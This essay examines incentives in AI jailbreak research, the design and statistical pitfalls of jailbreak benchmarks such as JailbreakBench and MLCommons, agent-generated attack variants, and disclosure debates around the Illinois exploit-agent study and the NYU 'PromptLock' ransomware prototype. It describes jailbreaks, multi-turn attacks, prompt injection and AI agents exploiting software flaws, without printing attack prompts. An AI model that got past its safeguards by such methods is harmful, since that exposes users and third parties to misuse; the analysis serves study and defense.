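The best-known figures of this kind are impressions. *The Jailbreak Arms Race (And Why Defense Keeps Losing)*, a student's blog post, contrasts three months spent on a new attack with a year spent on a defense that reviewers reject for not covering every threat. The blogger has talked to several researchers who left defense work for this reason, but admits that attack work is not always so easy. HackAPrompt is a useful check on the comparison, because an attack project that took a year would yield 0.4 papers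 a year at the same invented 40% acceptance rate, hardly more than the defense project.

If real projects resemble the example, accepting more defense papers at a conference would help only to a limited extent. Longer grants and programs would help more, as would employers who counted one defense paper as much as several attack papers. Rando's advice would not close the gap either. He asks for higher standards for attacks, but he also wants to keep standards for defenses high, so defense projects would stay slow.

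### Three replies

The ICLR Blogposts version of the post includes three replies that Rando collected from colleagues. One is that researchers are bad at judging the impact of their own work, so reviewers have to take part. Rando agrees that people tend to believe their own paper is the one worth writing, but thinks that appeals like his still encourage reflection. He suggests asking outside colleagues about a project while planning it.

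This reply exposes a weakness in his approach. A student who expects to publish a paper on a variant has a strong incentive to decide that the variant is important. Reviewers are less biased, but they see the work only after the student has done it, so a rejection means months of wasted work. To prevent this, conference rules would have to tell students the standard in advance. Supervisors and mentors are in a better position because they can object before the work begins.

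Another reply is that incremental work trains people and builds a community, which may eventually produce a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but would rather newcomers work on problems where one more person makes a bigger difference. The reply is a better argument for doing the work than for publishing it. A student can learn a lot from reproducing and varying a known attack, just as chemistry students learn from experiments with known results, which nobody expects a conference to publish. But a student who needs a publication cannot easily spend months on practice that does not lead to one.

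The remaining reply is that systems are becoming more robust in practice. Rando accepts this but attributes most of the progress to companies adding components around the model and hiding much of the system from users. He considers this useful for protecting people now, but it does not solve the worst case, in which an attacker who tries hard enough gets through. He wrote that every system had been broken in some way. Closed systems also make it harder for outsiders to measure progress. Rando, Jie Zhang and colleagues argue at greater length in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that researchers had made slow progress even on simple problems with earlier models, partly because of careless evaluation, and that work on language models has made matters worse.

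A 2026 study of a related problem supports Rando's caution. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied whether models can tell their own privileged text from text supplied by an untrusted user. Simon Willison, in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, reports that the models cannot. The study also tries to explain the failure, as Rando wants more papers to do.

If more robust products make the newest models slower to break, attack projects would also lose some of their speed advantage for students. Some students might then take up other problems. Others might attack older or weaker models, where high success rates are easier to get but less valuable by Rando's first test.

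### When an AI agent can write the variant

*Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov et al., 2026) showed that AI agents can now generate new variants of known attacks. A variant has usually earned credit because it took skill and effort to make and developers learned something new from it. If an agent can produce one easily, it is weaker evidence of the researcher's skill. Developers also learn less from it, because they could have run the agent themselves. They still need variants to test their safeguards, but that is routine engineering, and a paper is a poor format for it.

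The incentive to write such papers could still grow. In the invented example, an agent that cut an attack project from three months to one would raise the student's output from 1.6 accepted papers a year to 4.8. Reviewers would have to accept only 13% of these papers, down from 40%, to return the output to 1.6. If they kept judging each paper as they do now, they would reward students for running the agent as often as possible.

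The usual novelty standard would not help reviewers much. The abstract of *Claudini* calls the agents' algorithms novel, which they are in the sense that nobody had written them before. But the agents started from more than 30 published methods, so the results are closer to what Rando calls better attacks on an existing vulnerability. To discount such work, reviewers would have to ask whether a paper reveals a new weakness or explains an old one, which takes more judgment than checking whether a method already exists.

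*Claudini* has earned credit, since it is listed in the 2026 program of the International Conference on Machine Learning. It was among the first papers to show that agents could do this, and it also examined how the agents worked and where they went wrong. A second paper that used another agent to find a few more variants would deserve less credit.

Panfilov and colleagues explain that this kind of attack research suits automation because it offers good starting points and "dense, quantitative feedback". An agent can use a single score to judge whether an attempt has improved, just as a student can. So the jailbreak projects that are easiest for a beginner may also be the easiest to automate, and a student who leaves the work to an agent gets less of the training that Rando's colleagues valued. Automation will also affect some defense work, since a small improvement to a filter can be scored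 too, and Panfilov and colleagues describe their result as an early sign that agents can automate incremental safety research as well. Their results do not show that agents can find the kind of new weakness Rando asks for, so a researcher who finds one still has a strong claim to credit.

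## Jailbreak benchmarks: what gets cited and what gets released

Researchers use benchmarks to show that a new jailbreak beats older ones. A benchmark's rules also affect how much researchers release, because some benchmarks require them to provide the prompts before listing an attack.

### How a leaderboard works

*JailbreakBench* uses a list of 100 harmful requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Of these, 55 are original and the rest come from earlier collections. The benchmark pairs each one with a harmless request on the same topic, because a defense could otherwise score well by refusing everything. It flags any defense that refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests.

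The judge is a language model, Llama-3-70B. The designers chose it from six candidates by comparing each candidate's verdicts with those of three experts on 300 prompt-response pairs. Llama-3-70B agreed with the experts' majority 90.7% of the time, compared with 56.0% for a program that matched set phrases. Researchers who submit an attack may not use the official judge to develop it, because they could produce prompts that fool the judge without jailbreaking the model.

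To enter an attack, researchers run their prompts through the benchmark's software and submit the results with their paper's title and author list. The website lists each attack with its success rate, the average number of queries it took, and links to the paper and the artifacts. The artifacts are the prompts, the models' responses and the judge's verdicts, and anyone can download them.

The first results covered four attacks on four models. PAIR and GCG are automated attacks from 2023.

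| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| Most popular prompt on Jailbreak Chat | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

### What the ranking rewards

The prompt from Jailbreak Chat, a website Alex Albert started as a student, led on Vicuna by one request, or one percentage point, but failed on every request to the other three models.

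A lead this small could easily be due to chance. If the 100 requests were a random sample of harmful requests, the difference between scores of 70% and 75% would have a standard error of about six points. Testing both attacks on the same requests makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the website doesn't report margins of error for its success rates. Large leads also become impossible once an attack scores very high. On GPT-3.5, the best of the first four attacks scored 93%, so a later attack could beat it by at most seven points.

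Researchers can also improve their results by using fewer queries. On Llama 2, the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues took an average of 25 queries, compared with 256,000 for GCG, which is a real gain in efficiency. But the table doesn't show whether an attack exposes a new weakness, which Javier Rando wants jailbreak papers to do. A variant that raises a known attack's success rate from 70% to 75% moves up the table, but a paper explaining why the attack works can't be ranked because it has no score.

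The *JailbreakBench* leaderboard also gives teams a reason to release their prompts. Maple and colleagues describe open artifacts as a condition of submission, so a team that withholds its prompts for safety reasons can report a success rate in its own paper but cannot appear on the leaderboard. Submissions consist of prompts and settings, so a team could keep the program that generated the prompts private.

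The benchmark also benefits its designers by drawing attention to their own papers. Two of its first four entries, PAIR and the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, came from people who also built the benchmark. This is hard to avoid in a small field, where the people who know the attacks best often build the tests.

### Runnable code and citations

Chu and colleagues found a link between working code and citations, which is the best evidence on whether researchers benefit from releasing their code. Most of the team work at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. Their March 2026 study covers papers published between the launch of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and November 1, 2024. They searched two academic databases and found 31 benchmarks. Twelve deal with jailbreaks, thirteen with hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) and six with prompt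 injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. For comparison, they took 382 other papers on the same subjects from four curated lists.

Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run each benchmark's code, with a four-hour limit, and the team kept the better result. The code ran for 68% of the benchmarks, and without changes for 39%. To compare older and newer papers fairly, the team used citation density, the average number of citations per day since release, excluding self-citations.

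Benchmarks with runnable code had a higher citation density than benchmarks without accessible code (p = 0.004). So did the smaller group whose code ran without changes (p = 0.005). Having code and data available, whether or not the code worked, was not significantly associated with citations (p = 0.058). The percentages imply small groups, about 21 benchmarks with runnable code and about seven with no code to run.

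Citation density correlated at 0.71 with the highest h-index among a benchmark's authors. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) The researchers' prominence may therefore explain both the working code and the citations, and Chu and colleagues say they could not separate its effect from the quality of the work.

Only 44% of the other 382 papers had an accessible repository, compared with 87% of the benchmarks, yet the two groups did not differ significantly in citation density (p = 0.309). If putting code online were enough to attract citations, the benchmarks should have been ahead. The comparison is rough because people use a benchmark differently from an attack or a defense. But all 382 papers were prominent enough for curated lists, and more than half had no accessible code, so a paper can get noticed without it.

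The study provides weaker evidence about maximal disclosure because it did not measure how much harmful material each repository contained. Chu and colleagues counted data as available even when authors had released only part of it for ethical reasons, as long as the main scripts ran. A benchmark released without its most dangerous material could therefore still fall into the more heavily cited group.

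The benchmark's early uses support the same conclusion. *JailbreakBench* lists nine papers that used it in the first two months. Six used the list of requests, two used the archived jailbreaks and one used the judge's instructions. Nine papers are too few to be conclusive, but most of this reuse did not require a public archive of working jailbreaks.

### What the archive contains

In a case study of that archive, Chu and colleagues found 1,803 responses from four models to five kinds of attack. The archive marked 940 of them as successful jailbreaks. The harmful responses were in plain text, without a warning or any control over who could download them. Only 6% of the 31 benchmarks included ethical guidance in their repositories.

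The missing guidance may reflect neglect more than any reward for leaving it out. Most of the papers discussed ethics, and *JailbreakBench* did so at some length. Its designers sent their artifacts and results to leading AI companies before publishing. They defended release by arguing that the code for most jailbreaks was already public, that search engines could find most of the requested information, and that developers could use the prompts to train safer models.

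The argument about code may overstate how much was public. Fewer than half of the 382 other papers in the CISPA study, 246 of which were about jailbreaks, had an accessible repository. The group includes defenses, so the rate may have been higher for attacks alone. The argument about search engines was reasonable for the older models in the archive, but it weakens as models become able to do things that a search engine cannot.

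*JailbreakBench* describes training on its prompts as an expected benefit of releasing them, while Maple and colleagues keep their prompts private partly to prevent such training, because it can inflate scores.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

A paper's success rate depends heavily on its judge. The false alarm rate is the share of failed jailbreaks that a judge counts as successes, and the miss rate is the share of successes that it counts as failures. Then

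measured rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate.

Suppose an attack actually works on 30% of requests. Given the error rates that *JailbreakBench* found for its six candidate judges, the phrase-matching program would put the success rate at 72%, Llama-3-70B at 36%, and Llama Guard, an older safety model, at 18%. The error rates may not carry over to new responses, but if they do, the choice of judge alone can make one attack look four times as successful as another that works equally well.

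Repeated attempts can have an even larger effect. Suppose the homework assistant that should give only hints has a 20% chance of giving away the answer on each attempt. A team that makes one attempt per problem will report about 20%. If another team makes ten independent attempts and counts any success, the chance for each problem is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89,

so the team will report about 89% for the same attack on the same assistant.

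Readers cannot reliably convert one figure into the other. If each attempt had a 40% chance of success on half the problems and no chance on the other half, the average for one attempt would still be 20%, but ten attempts per problem would solve only about 50% of the problems. To compare the two teams, a reader would need the results for each problem.

Some public rankings openly use repeated attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a Gray Swan tracker that reports how often prompt injection works within 15 attacks. The most vulnerable model failed 94.3% of the time, which would mean a success rate of about 17% per attack if the attacks were independent and equally likely to work.

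The choice of requests also affects an attack's measured success rate. GCG scored lower on *JailbreakBench* than in earlier papers, and *JailbreakBench* attributes the difference mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. A new attack might therefore have a higher published rate than GCG because it was tested on easier requests.

Which model looks safer can depend on the test. Cisco, a networking and security company, tested 15 models with single prompts and with longer conversations, in which the attacker could adapt after a refusal. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest rate of all in conversations, about 8%. Cisco (2026) also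 reports that turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate in conversations by 44.83 percentage points, so an attack paper would look far more impressive if it tested the model with that mode off.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* made a general complaint in 2025, and critics became more specific in 2026. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit pointed out that a success rate can change from one run to the next because the attack, the model and the judge all involve chance. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal argued that many attacks have adjustable settings, so a single figure may describe only one version of an attack. If one team tries 20 settings and reports the best result, while a rival tries two, the first team's attack may appear better just because the team tried more settings. They propose reporting how success varies across settings, which would make small gains harder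 to claim because the ranges for two similar attacks would often overlap.

Researchers who use the same benchmark may not run the same test, because they may have repaired its code in different, undocumented ways. Chu and colleagues found that six of 27 benchmark repositories had problems with the software that connected them to OpenAI's models. Their two testers repaired the code differently, and both versions ran.

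### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that builds AI benchmarks, tried to address several of these problems. In February it said that ad hoc jailbreak tests were hard to defend, and published a scheme for classifying attacks (MLCommons, 2026). The full test, by Maple and colleagues, followed later that year and covers eight open-weight models, which anyone can download.

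The test sends every request to a model twice, once in plain form and once as a jailbreak. There are 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and the results cover 11 attacks. The main measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses to jailbreaks.

Across the eight models, 11.08% of responses to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% under attack, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. For requests about sexual content, the unsafe share fell from 20.31% to 17.67% under attack. An ordinary attack paper could report 17.67% as its success rate without showing that decrease.

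The judge scores whether a response treats the harmful behavior as acceptable and whether it gives practical help, so it can catch a response that condemns an act and then explains how to do it. But on responses that people had labeled, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe.

Those error rates cannot apply to the whole benchmark. A judge that flagged 37.9% of all safe responses would report an unsafe share of at least 37.9%, about twice the 18.65% measured under attack. The labeled responses were probably harder to judge than most of the others. Readers therefore cannot use the published error rates to correct the results. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe shares as precise and consider the judge stable enough only to grade models relative to one another.

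The benchmark does not solve the problem of adjustable settings either. Its team tried several versions of each attack on about 15 practice requests and kept those with the highest success rates. Testing them on separate requests avoids some of the selection bias, but the results still describe only strong versions of each attack.

The larger departure from *JailbreakBench* is in what MLCommons releases.

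| Material | JailbreakBench | MLCommons v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the attacks | Public | Withheld |
| Jailbreak prompts and model responses | Public | For authorized reviewers only |
| Judge | Public model and instructions | Public scoring rules and error rates, but the models and instructions are withheld |
| Results | Each attack on each model | Overall result for each model, with averages for broad kinds of attack and harm |

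An earlier version withheld the names of the tested models, according to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. The 2026 version names them, which exposes developers to more criticism, but still protects the attack prompts. It does not yet report each model's results for each kind of harm, because Maple and colleagues want to publish such sensitive results only with margins of error, which they cannot yet calculate properly.

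In June 2026, MLCommons argued for this approach in the post "The patch model is breaking". Maple and colleagues cite the post on the risk that results meant for developers will also show attackers which systems are weak and which kinds of attack work. They explain that conventional disclosure deals with a single defect, while a benchmark compares many systems in public. No developer can repair every downloaded copy of an open-weight model, so a short delay before publication would do little to protect the model.

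Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, are more optimistic about repairs. They write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. The disagreement depends partly on the kind of model. A company that hosts its own chatbot can add a filter for all users at once, but all eight models in the MLCommons test are open-weight.

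Secrecy probably does more to protect the test than to prevent misuse. MLCommons took all its attacks from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a determined attacker could find many of the same methods, though not the finished prompts or a list of which ones worked best. A developer trying to train a model to pass this particular test would have a much harder time.

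### Whether MLCommons changes the incentive

The MLCommons benchmark lacks two incentives that *JailbreakBench* creates. It does not rank attacks, so a student cannot move up a leaderboard by raising a success rate from 70% to 75%, and researchers can take part without publishing their prompts. Its paper has more than 30 authors, who can claim credit for a benchmark that withholds its most sensitive material. Other benchmark teams can cite it as a precedent for withholding theirs.

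MLCommons keeps the attack names in its benchmark secret, so a researcher whose method it selected gets no public recognition, and readers of the results have no reason to cite the original paper. Publishing a preprint with working prompts still brings a researcher credit for being first, possible citations and a place on an open leaderboard. The timestamped submissions that Maple and colleagues suggest could also establish who was first, but they would help a student only if conference reviewers and employers accepted them as evidence.

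Restricted access also makes the work harder to build on, because researchers have no prompts or code to run when comparing a new attack with older ones. If releasing runnable code leads to more citations, the benchmark should receive fewer than an open one of similar quality and prominence. Its citations over the next few years will provide some evidence, although the consortium's reputation will make them hard to interpret. Partial release is another possibility. Scale AI has released 500 of the more than 1,010 adversarial prompts in *Fortress*, its benchmark for national security and public safety risks, so outsiders can inspect part of the test while the rest stays private.

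Rankings of models more clearly shift the pressure onto developers. FAR.AI, a nonprofit run by Adam Gleave, launched one in July 2026. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports how much it costs to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity. The team ran 1,500 combinations of publicly documented techniques against each model. A jailbreak that met this standard cost about $58 to find for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost above $14,200. The ranking embarrasses developers with weak safeguards and gives nobody credit for a slightly better attack, though it still depends on techniques that other researchers have published.

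A third approach would rate jailbreaks by the harm they make possible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale gives each jailbreak four scores from zero to three, for how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The first score matters most and limits the others. The scale is a draft, open for comment until December 21, and the group advises against relying on it yet. Anthropic has also said it is working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a benchmark for jailbreaks' outcomes and impact, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

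Under such a scale, a jailbreak with a high success rate would still get a low rating if it gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. That would discourage many of the variants Rando complains about. But to get a high rating, researchers would have to show that a jailbroken model could do something seriously harmful, so they could start competing to demonstrate more dangerous capabilities instead of small gains in success rates.

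## University demonstrations of AI hacking: Illinois in 2024 and New York in 2025

Two university teams had already drawn wide coverage for capability demonstrations, even though both withheld sensitive material. In April 2024, a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported that an AI agent could break into systems through known software flaws. In August 2025, a security company announced that it had discovered AI-powered ransomware (software that locks or steals a victim's files and demands payment), unaware that a team at New York University (NYU) had written it as an experiment.

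### The Illinois test

Software makers usually fix a flaw before they publish a description of it, but many users install the fix late. Until they do, attackers can use the description to help exploit the flaw. Security researchers call such a flaw a one-day vulnerability. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could exploit these flaws without human help.

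The Illinois researchers used 15 flaws in open-source software. Fourteen came from CVE, the public catalog of numbered vulnerabilities, and one came from an academic paper. They chose only flaws they could reproduce on an isolated test system, which ruled out closed-source software and many catalog entries with incomplete descriptions. Eight of the flaws were rated high or critical in severity. Eleven became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized them. The agent was a program of only 91 lines that gave a model a web browser, search results and other ordinary tools.

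| Test | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the description, any of five attempts | 87% (13 of 15) |
| GPT-4 with the description, average for one attempt | 40% |
| GPT-4 without the description, any of five attempts | 7% (1 of 15) |
| Nine other models with the description | 0% |

The 87% success rate became the headline, but the rate for a single attempt was less than half that. Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases and exploited only one. Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it. Two open-source scanning programs also scored zero, but that comparison means little because the team could not run the scanners on several of the flaws and notes that they cannot exploit flaws on their own.

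The cost comparison is weaker still. The agent's attempts cost $3.52 on average, or $8.80 per success. Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would cost $25, assuming half an hour of work at $50 an hour, but they didn't time anyone. At that rate, an expert who needed ten minutes would have cost $8.33, slightly less than the agent.

The team told OpenAI about its findings before publication, and OpenAI asked it not to release the prompts publicly. Fang and colleagues agreed to share them only on request, which made their results harder for other researchers to check. They had faced the same problem with a second group's work, which reported much weaker results on hacking tests. Fang and colleagues suspected that the prompt explained most of the difference, but could not check because that group had not released its agent's details.

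### Whether GPT-4 worked out the attacks

The most detailed criticism came within weeks from Chris Rohlf, a security specialist. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) reports finding public exploits for 11 of the flaws. The official database entries linked to these exploits, most of which were only a few lines long. The agent could search the web, so GPT-4 may have found and run an existing exploit. Rohlf considered this useful automation, but not evidence that the model could work out an attack on its own. When he gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw and no web access, it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits supplied.

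If Rohlf is right, the training cutoff offers little reassurance, because an agent can look up what the model has not memorized. The fall from 87% to 7% fits either account. Fang and colleagues emphasize that an agent without the description has to find the flaw first, but it also doesn't know which published exploit to look for. The Illinois team wrote that many disclosures lack step-by-step instructions, so attackers have to reconstruct the steps. Rohlf's search suggests that attackers would not have to do this for most of the flaws the team chose. The team was more cautious about GPT-4's apparent "emergent capability", which it said needed more investigation.

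Repeating the test without web search would settle most of the dispute. Even a list of the pages the agent opened would help, and it would reveal little to attackers if the exploits on those pages were already public. OpenAI had asked the team to keep its prompts private, but Rohlf found no published agent code or model outputs either. He argued that releasing all of it would endanger nobody, since we should assume attackers have similar tools. That is plausible for flaws with public exploits, though somebody could have used a working agent against other targets.

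Whether an agent writes an exploit or downloads one matters a great deal for research credit, though it hardly matters to people who run unpatched software. A program that retrieves and runs known exploits is a modest engineering result, while a model that could work out its own attacks would have been a major finding in 2024.

### The afterlife of the 87%

Rohlf examined the result and wrote his criticism after seeing media coverage of it. The paper also contains an error that a careful reviewer might have caught. Fang and colleagues write that without descriptions of the flaws, GPT-4 found 55.6% of those published after its training cutoff. That would be about six of 11, but they also report that it found only five of all 15 flaws under the same condition.

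Some of the coverage was skeptical. ITPro's *AI’s use as a hacking tool has been overhyped* reported the study under that headline, and Koshy (2024), in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*, recommended Rohlf's criticism to a security mailing list the day after it appeared. But *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) still repeats the 87% in its summary of the study and leaves out the 40% and the 7%. It also describes the scanners that scored zero as commercial products, although the Illinois team tested open-source ones.

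The group's next paper claimed that teams of agents could exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that had not been described to the agents in advance. *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, a post on the widely read blog Schneier on Security, called the research interesting and reprinted the abstract, which acknowledges that earlier agents did poorly on such flaws. The April paper had likewise played down the group's February 2024 announcement that agents could "autonomously hack websites", describing the sites as "toy websites". Rohlf had also criticized the February paper, in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024). Researchers normally build on the limits of their earlier work, but each of these papers also had a new title announcing what agents could do.

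AI systems have since far exceeded these scores. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working from 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, built eight working exploits on its own. This result makes out of date Rohlf's view, which he limited to the models of 2024, that there was little evidence models could exploit complex flaws, but it doesn't explain how GPT-4 got its 87%.

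### How an NYU experiment became "PromptLock"

The NYU team built a prototype in which a language model directs a ransomware attack while it is under way. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) tested it in isolated environments that simulated a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. The models found between 63% and 96% of the sensitive material, depending on the environment, according to NYU's student newspaper, Washington Square News (2025). The prototype could not break into a computer or spread to others, and had no advanced means of avoiding detection. Raz and colleagues wrote that they had released no usable ransomware samples.

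Yet the prototype got out. Md Raz, the doctoral student who led the paper, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that the team had uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing. VirusTotal checks suspicious files with many antivirus programs, and security companies search it for new threats. The team had not clearly marked the files as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*.

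Anton Cherepanov of the security company ESET found the files on the morning of August 26, and ESET announced the "first known" AI-powered ransomware later that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU’s Work* (2025). *PromptLock* (2025), an alert from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, repeated the claim on August 28 but dated the discovery to August 25. NYU also announced its own study on August 28, according to its *Cybersecurity News and Insights*.

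NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned where the ransomware came from two days after announcing it. ESET (2025) dates its public update to September 3, eight days after the announcement. In the update, ESET acknowledged that the files closely resembled the NYU prototype but maintained that they were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

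### Errors in the reports and in the corrections

ESET had been more careful in describing the threat than in calling PromptLock the first of its kind. It said that it had not seen PromptLock in real attacks and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. Its press release of August 27 also said that the Bitcoin address in the files reportedly belonged to the currency's creator. A ransom paid there would not have reached an attacker, which suggested that PromptLock was not the work of ordinary criminals. But the same release called the threat "very real" and suggested that it could be a turning point for cybercrime.

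Journalists were somewhat less cautious. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* attributed the files to hackers, and TechRadar's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been spotted* promised to explain "why we should all be worried". Witts (2025), in *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers*, wrote that ESET had found PromptLock "in the wild", a phrase security specialists use for malware that is actually circulating.

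Some of the corrections exaggerated ESET's mistake. ITnews wrote that ESET had mistaken the files for functional ransomware from malicious actors. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* attributed the "in the wild" claim to ESET. ESET made the smaller error of announcing a milestone without knowing who had written the files.

Whether PromptLock was the first AI-powered ransomware depends on the definition. Raz and colleagues at NYU claim, to their knowledge, the first demonstration of ransomware in which a language model runs the whole attack and adapts it to the victim. Their survey of earlier work includes a study in which Yamin and colleagues used language models to produce functional ransomware, and BlackMamba, a keylogger that had a model write some of its code as it ran. The NYU claim may well be true with all its qualifications, but headlines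 used the simpler phrase "AI-powered ransomware", which could also describe some of that earlier work.

### What the teams gained and what defenders learned

Raz told CyberScoop that the upload had been "a stroke of luck", and that presenting the prototype as being in the wild "really made coverage widespread". So the mistake brought the work more publicity, at least in Raz's judgment. The reports had also pushed the team to announce its work sooner than planned. NYU Tandon then promoted the story further, including in *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* and *AI-Powered Ransomware Is the Emerging Threat That Could Bring Down Your Organization*. Both name Raz as the lead author, which is valuable publicity for a doctoral student.

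| | Illinois, 2024 | NYU, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the authors gained | Press coverage, citations of the 87% two years later, and a follow-up paper that also drew attention | International coverage, university publicity for the lead author, and plans to present more at conferences |
| What they released | The paper, with the list of flaws and the scores, and prompts on request | The paper, with examples of prompts and generated code, and the files on VirusTotal |
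| What they withheld | Prompts, agent code and model outputs | Scripts, requests to the model and behavioral data |
| What defenders learned | A published description may let an agent attack unrepaired software, so repairs are urgent | How such ransomware behaves, and which parts of it security software can recognize |

Defenders learned more from the NYU prototype than from the Illinois agent, partly because they had the prototype's files. Raz and colleagues had written that traditional defenses are ineffective because the attack code changes every time. In an interview published by ESET, Cherepanov pointed out that the program requesting the code stays the same, so security products can recognize it. Both observations can be true, but Cherepanov's makes the threat look more manageable. ESET published fingerprints of seven samples, and Splunk's *Analytics Story* offers material for detecting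 the prototype. Nobody could examine the Illinois agent in the same way without asking the researchers for the details.

The NYU team also lost some control over the release of its prompts, because Cherepanov extracted them from the files and ESET published an image of one. A clear label on the upload would have prevented the false alarm but would not have kept the prompts under the team's control.

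The danger that the NYU team described was realistic. CyberScoop notes that Anthropic disclosed in the same month that a criminal had used Claude in data theft and extortion against at least 17 organizations. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* describes a later report in which Google's analysts found attackers using malware that relied on language models. NYU Tandon rightly treats this as confirmation of its team's warning, but it does not show that the prototype helped defenders prepare or that attackers copied it.

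### Rewards before checks, and the reach of corrections

ESET announced PromptLock as the "first" of its kind on the day of the discovery. Sharing the technical findings quickly made sense because other companies could use them to update their defenses. Those companies did not need to know whether PromptLock was the first, so that claim could have waited for a search of earlier work or for the author to come forward. But other companies could find the same files on VirusTotal, so ESET might have lost the credit by waiting. Academics have a similar incentive to post preprints early.

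The correction reached much of the trade press. Tom's Hardware published a second article, and Infosecurity Magazine added an update to its original story. *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, lists coverage by PCMag Australia, The Register and CyberScoop that had reported the ransomware's academic origin by September 5.

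The correction did not reach everyone. The South African broadcaster eNCA ran a story on September 6 about the "first ever" AI-powered ransomware, and the database's automated commentary classed it as an incident that had caused harm. ESET's press release carries no correction, and ESET's interview with Cherepanov does not mention NYU.

The PromptLock correction probably spread further than Rohlf's criticism because more people gained from it. Reporters got a second story at least as good as the first, and NYU got credit for the prototype, so it had good reason to contact news outlets. SecurityWeek could even keep its story alarming by opening the correction with the statement that AI-powered ransomware had arrived, though not in the form of PromptLock. Rohlf's post offered no new discovery to replace the one it questioned. These two cases suggest, but cannot establish, that a correction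 spreads more easily when it gives someone credit.

Another "first" claim followed in July 2026, when the security company Sysdig said it had documented the first ransomware attack carried out end to end by an AI agent, according to Slashdot's *AI Agent Executes 'First' End-To-End Ransomware Attack*. OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) lists it as the "first fully autonomous" attack of this kind. Sysdig's claim is more serious than ESET's because it describes the destruction of data in a working database. But such claims also multiply easily. ESET claimed the first known AI-powered ransomware, NYU the first research prototype run by a language model, and Sysdig the first complete attack by an agent. All three claims can be true under their own definitions, and all three made headlines within a year.

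## Publish, delay or withhold: Nicholas Carlini's attacks and the 2025 poetry study

The Illinois and NYU teams each decided what to withhold from a single project, but Nicholas Carlini has made that decision many times and has written down a rule for it. He published it in June 2024, after Ben Zhao, a computer science professor at the University of Chicago, criticized him on a public chat server with 15,000 members. Carlini had recently helped break Glaze, a tool Zhao's group built to protect artists' work. According to Carlini, Zhao thought Carlini did not care about people or actually improving security.

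### Carlini's rule

Under the rule, the more patchable a weakness is, the longer its finder should wait before publishing it. A weakness is patchable if the developer can remove it before others exploit it.

Most website flaws are easy to patch because the owner can fix the site for every visitor at once. After that, knowing about the flaw is useless to an attacker. Carlini's example of an unpatchable weakness is a break in AES, a standard method of encryption. Engineers could replace AES, but anyone who had already copied files encrypted with it could use the break to read them. Keeping the break secret wouldn't help the owners of those files, and more people would keep using AES to encrypt files.

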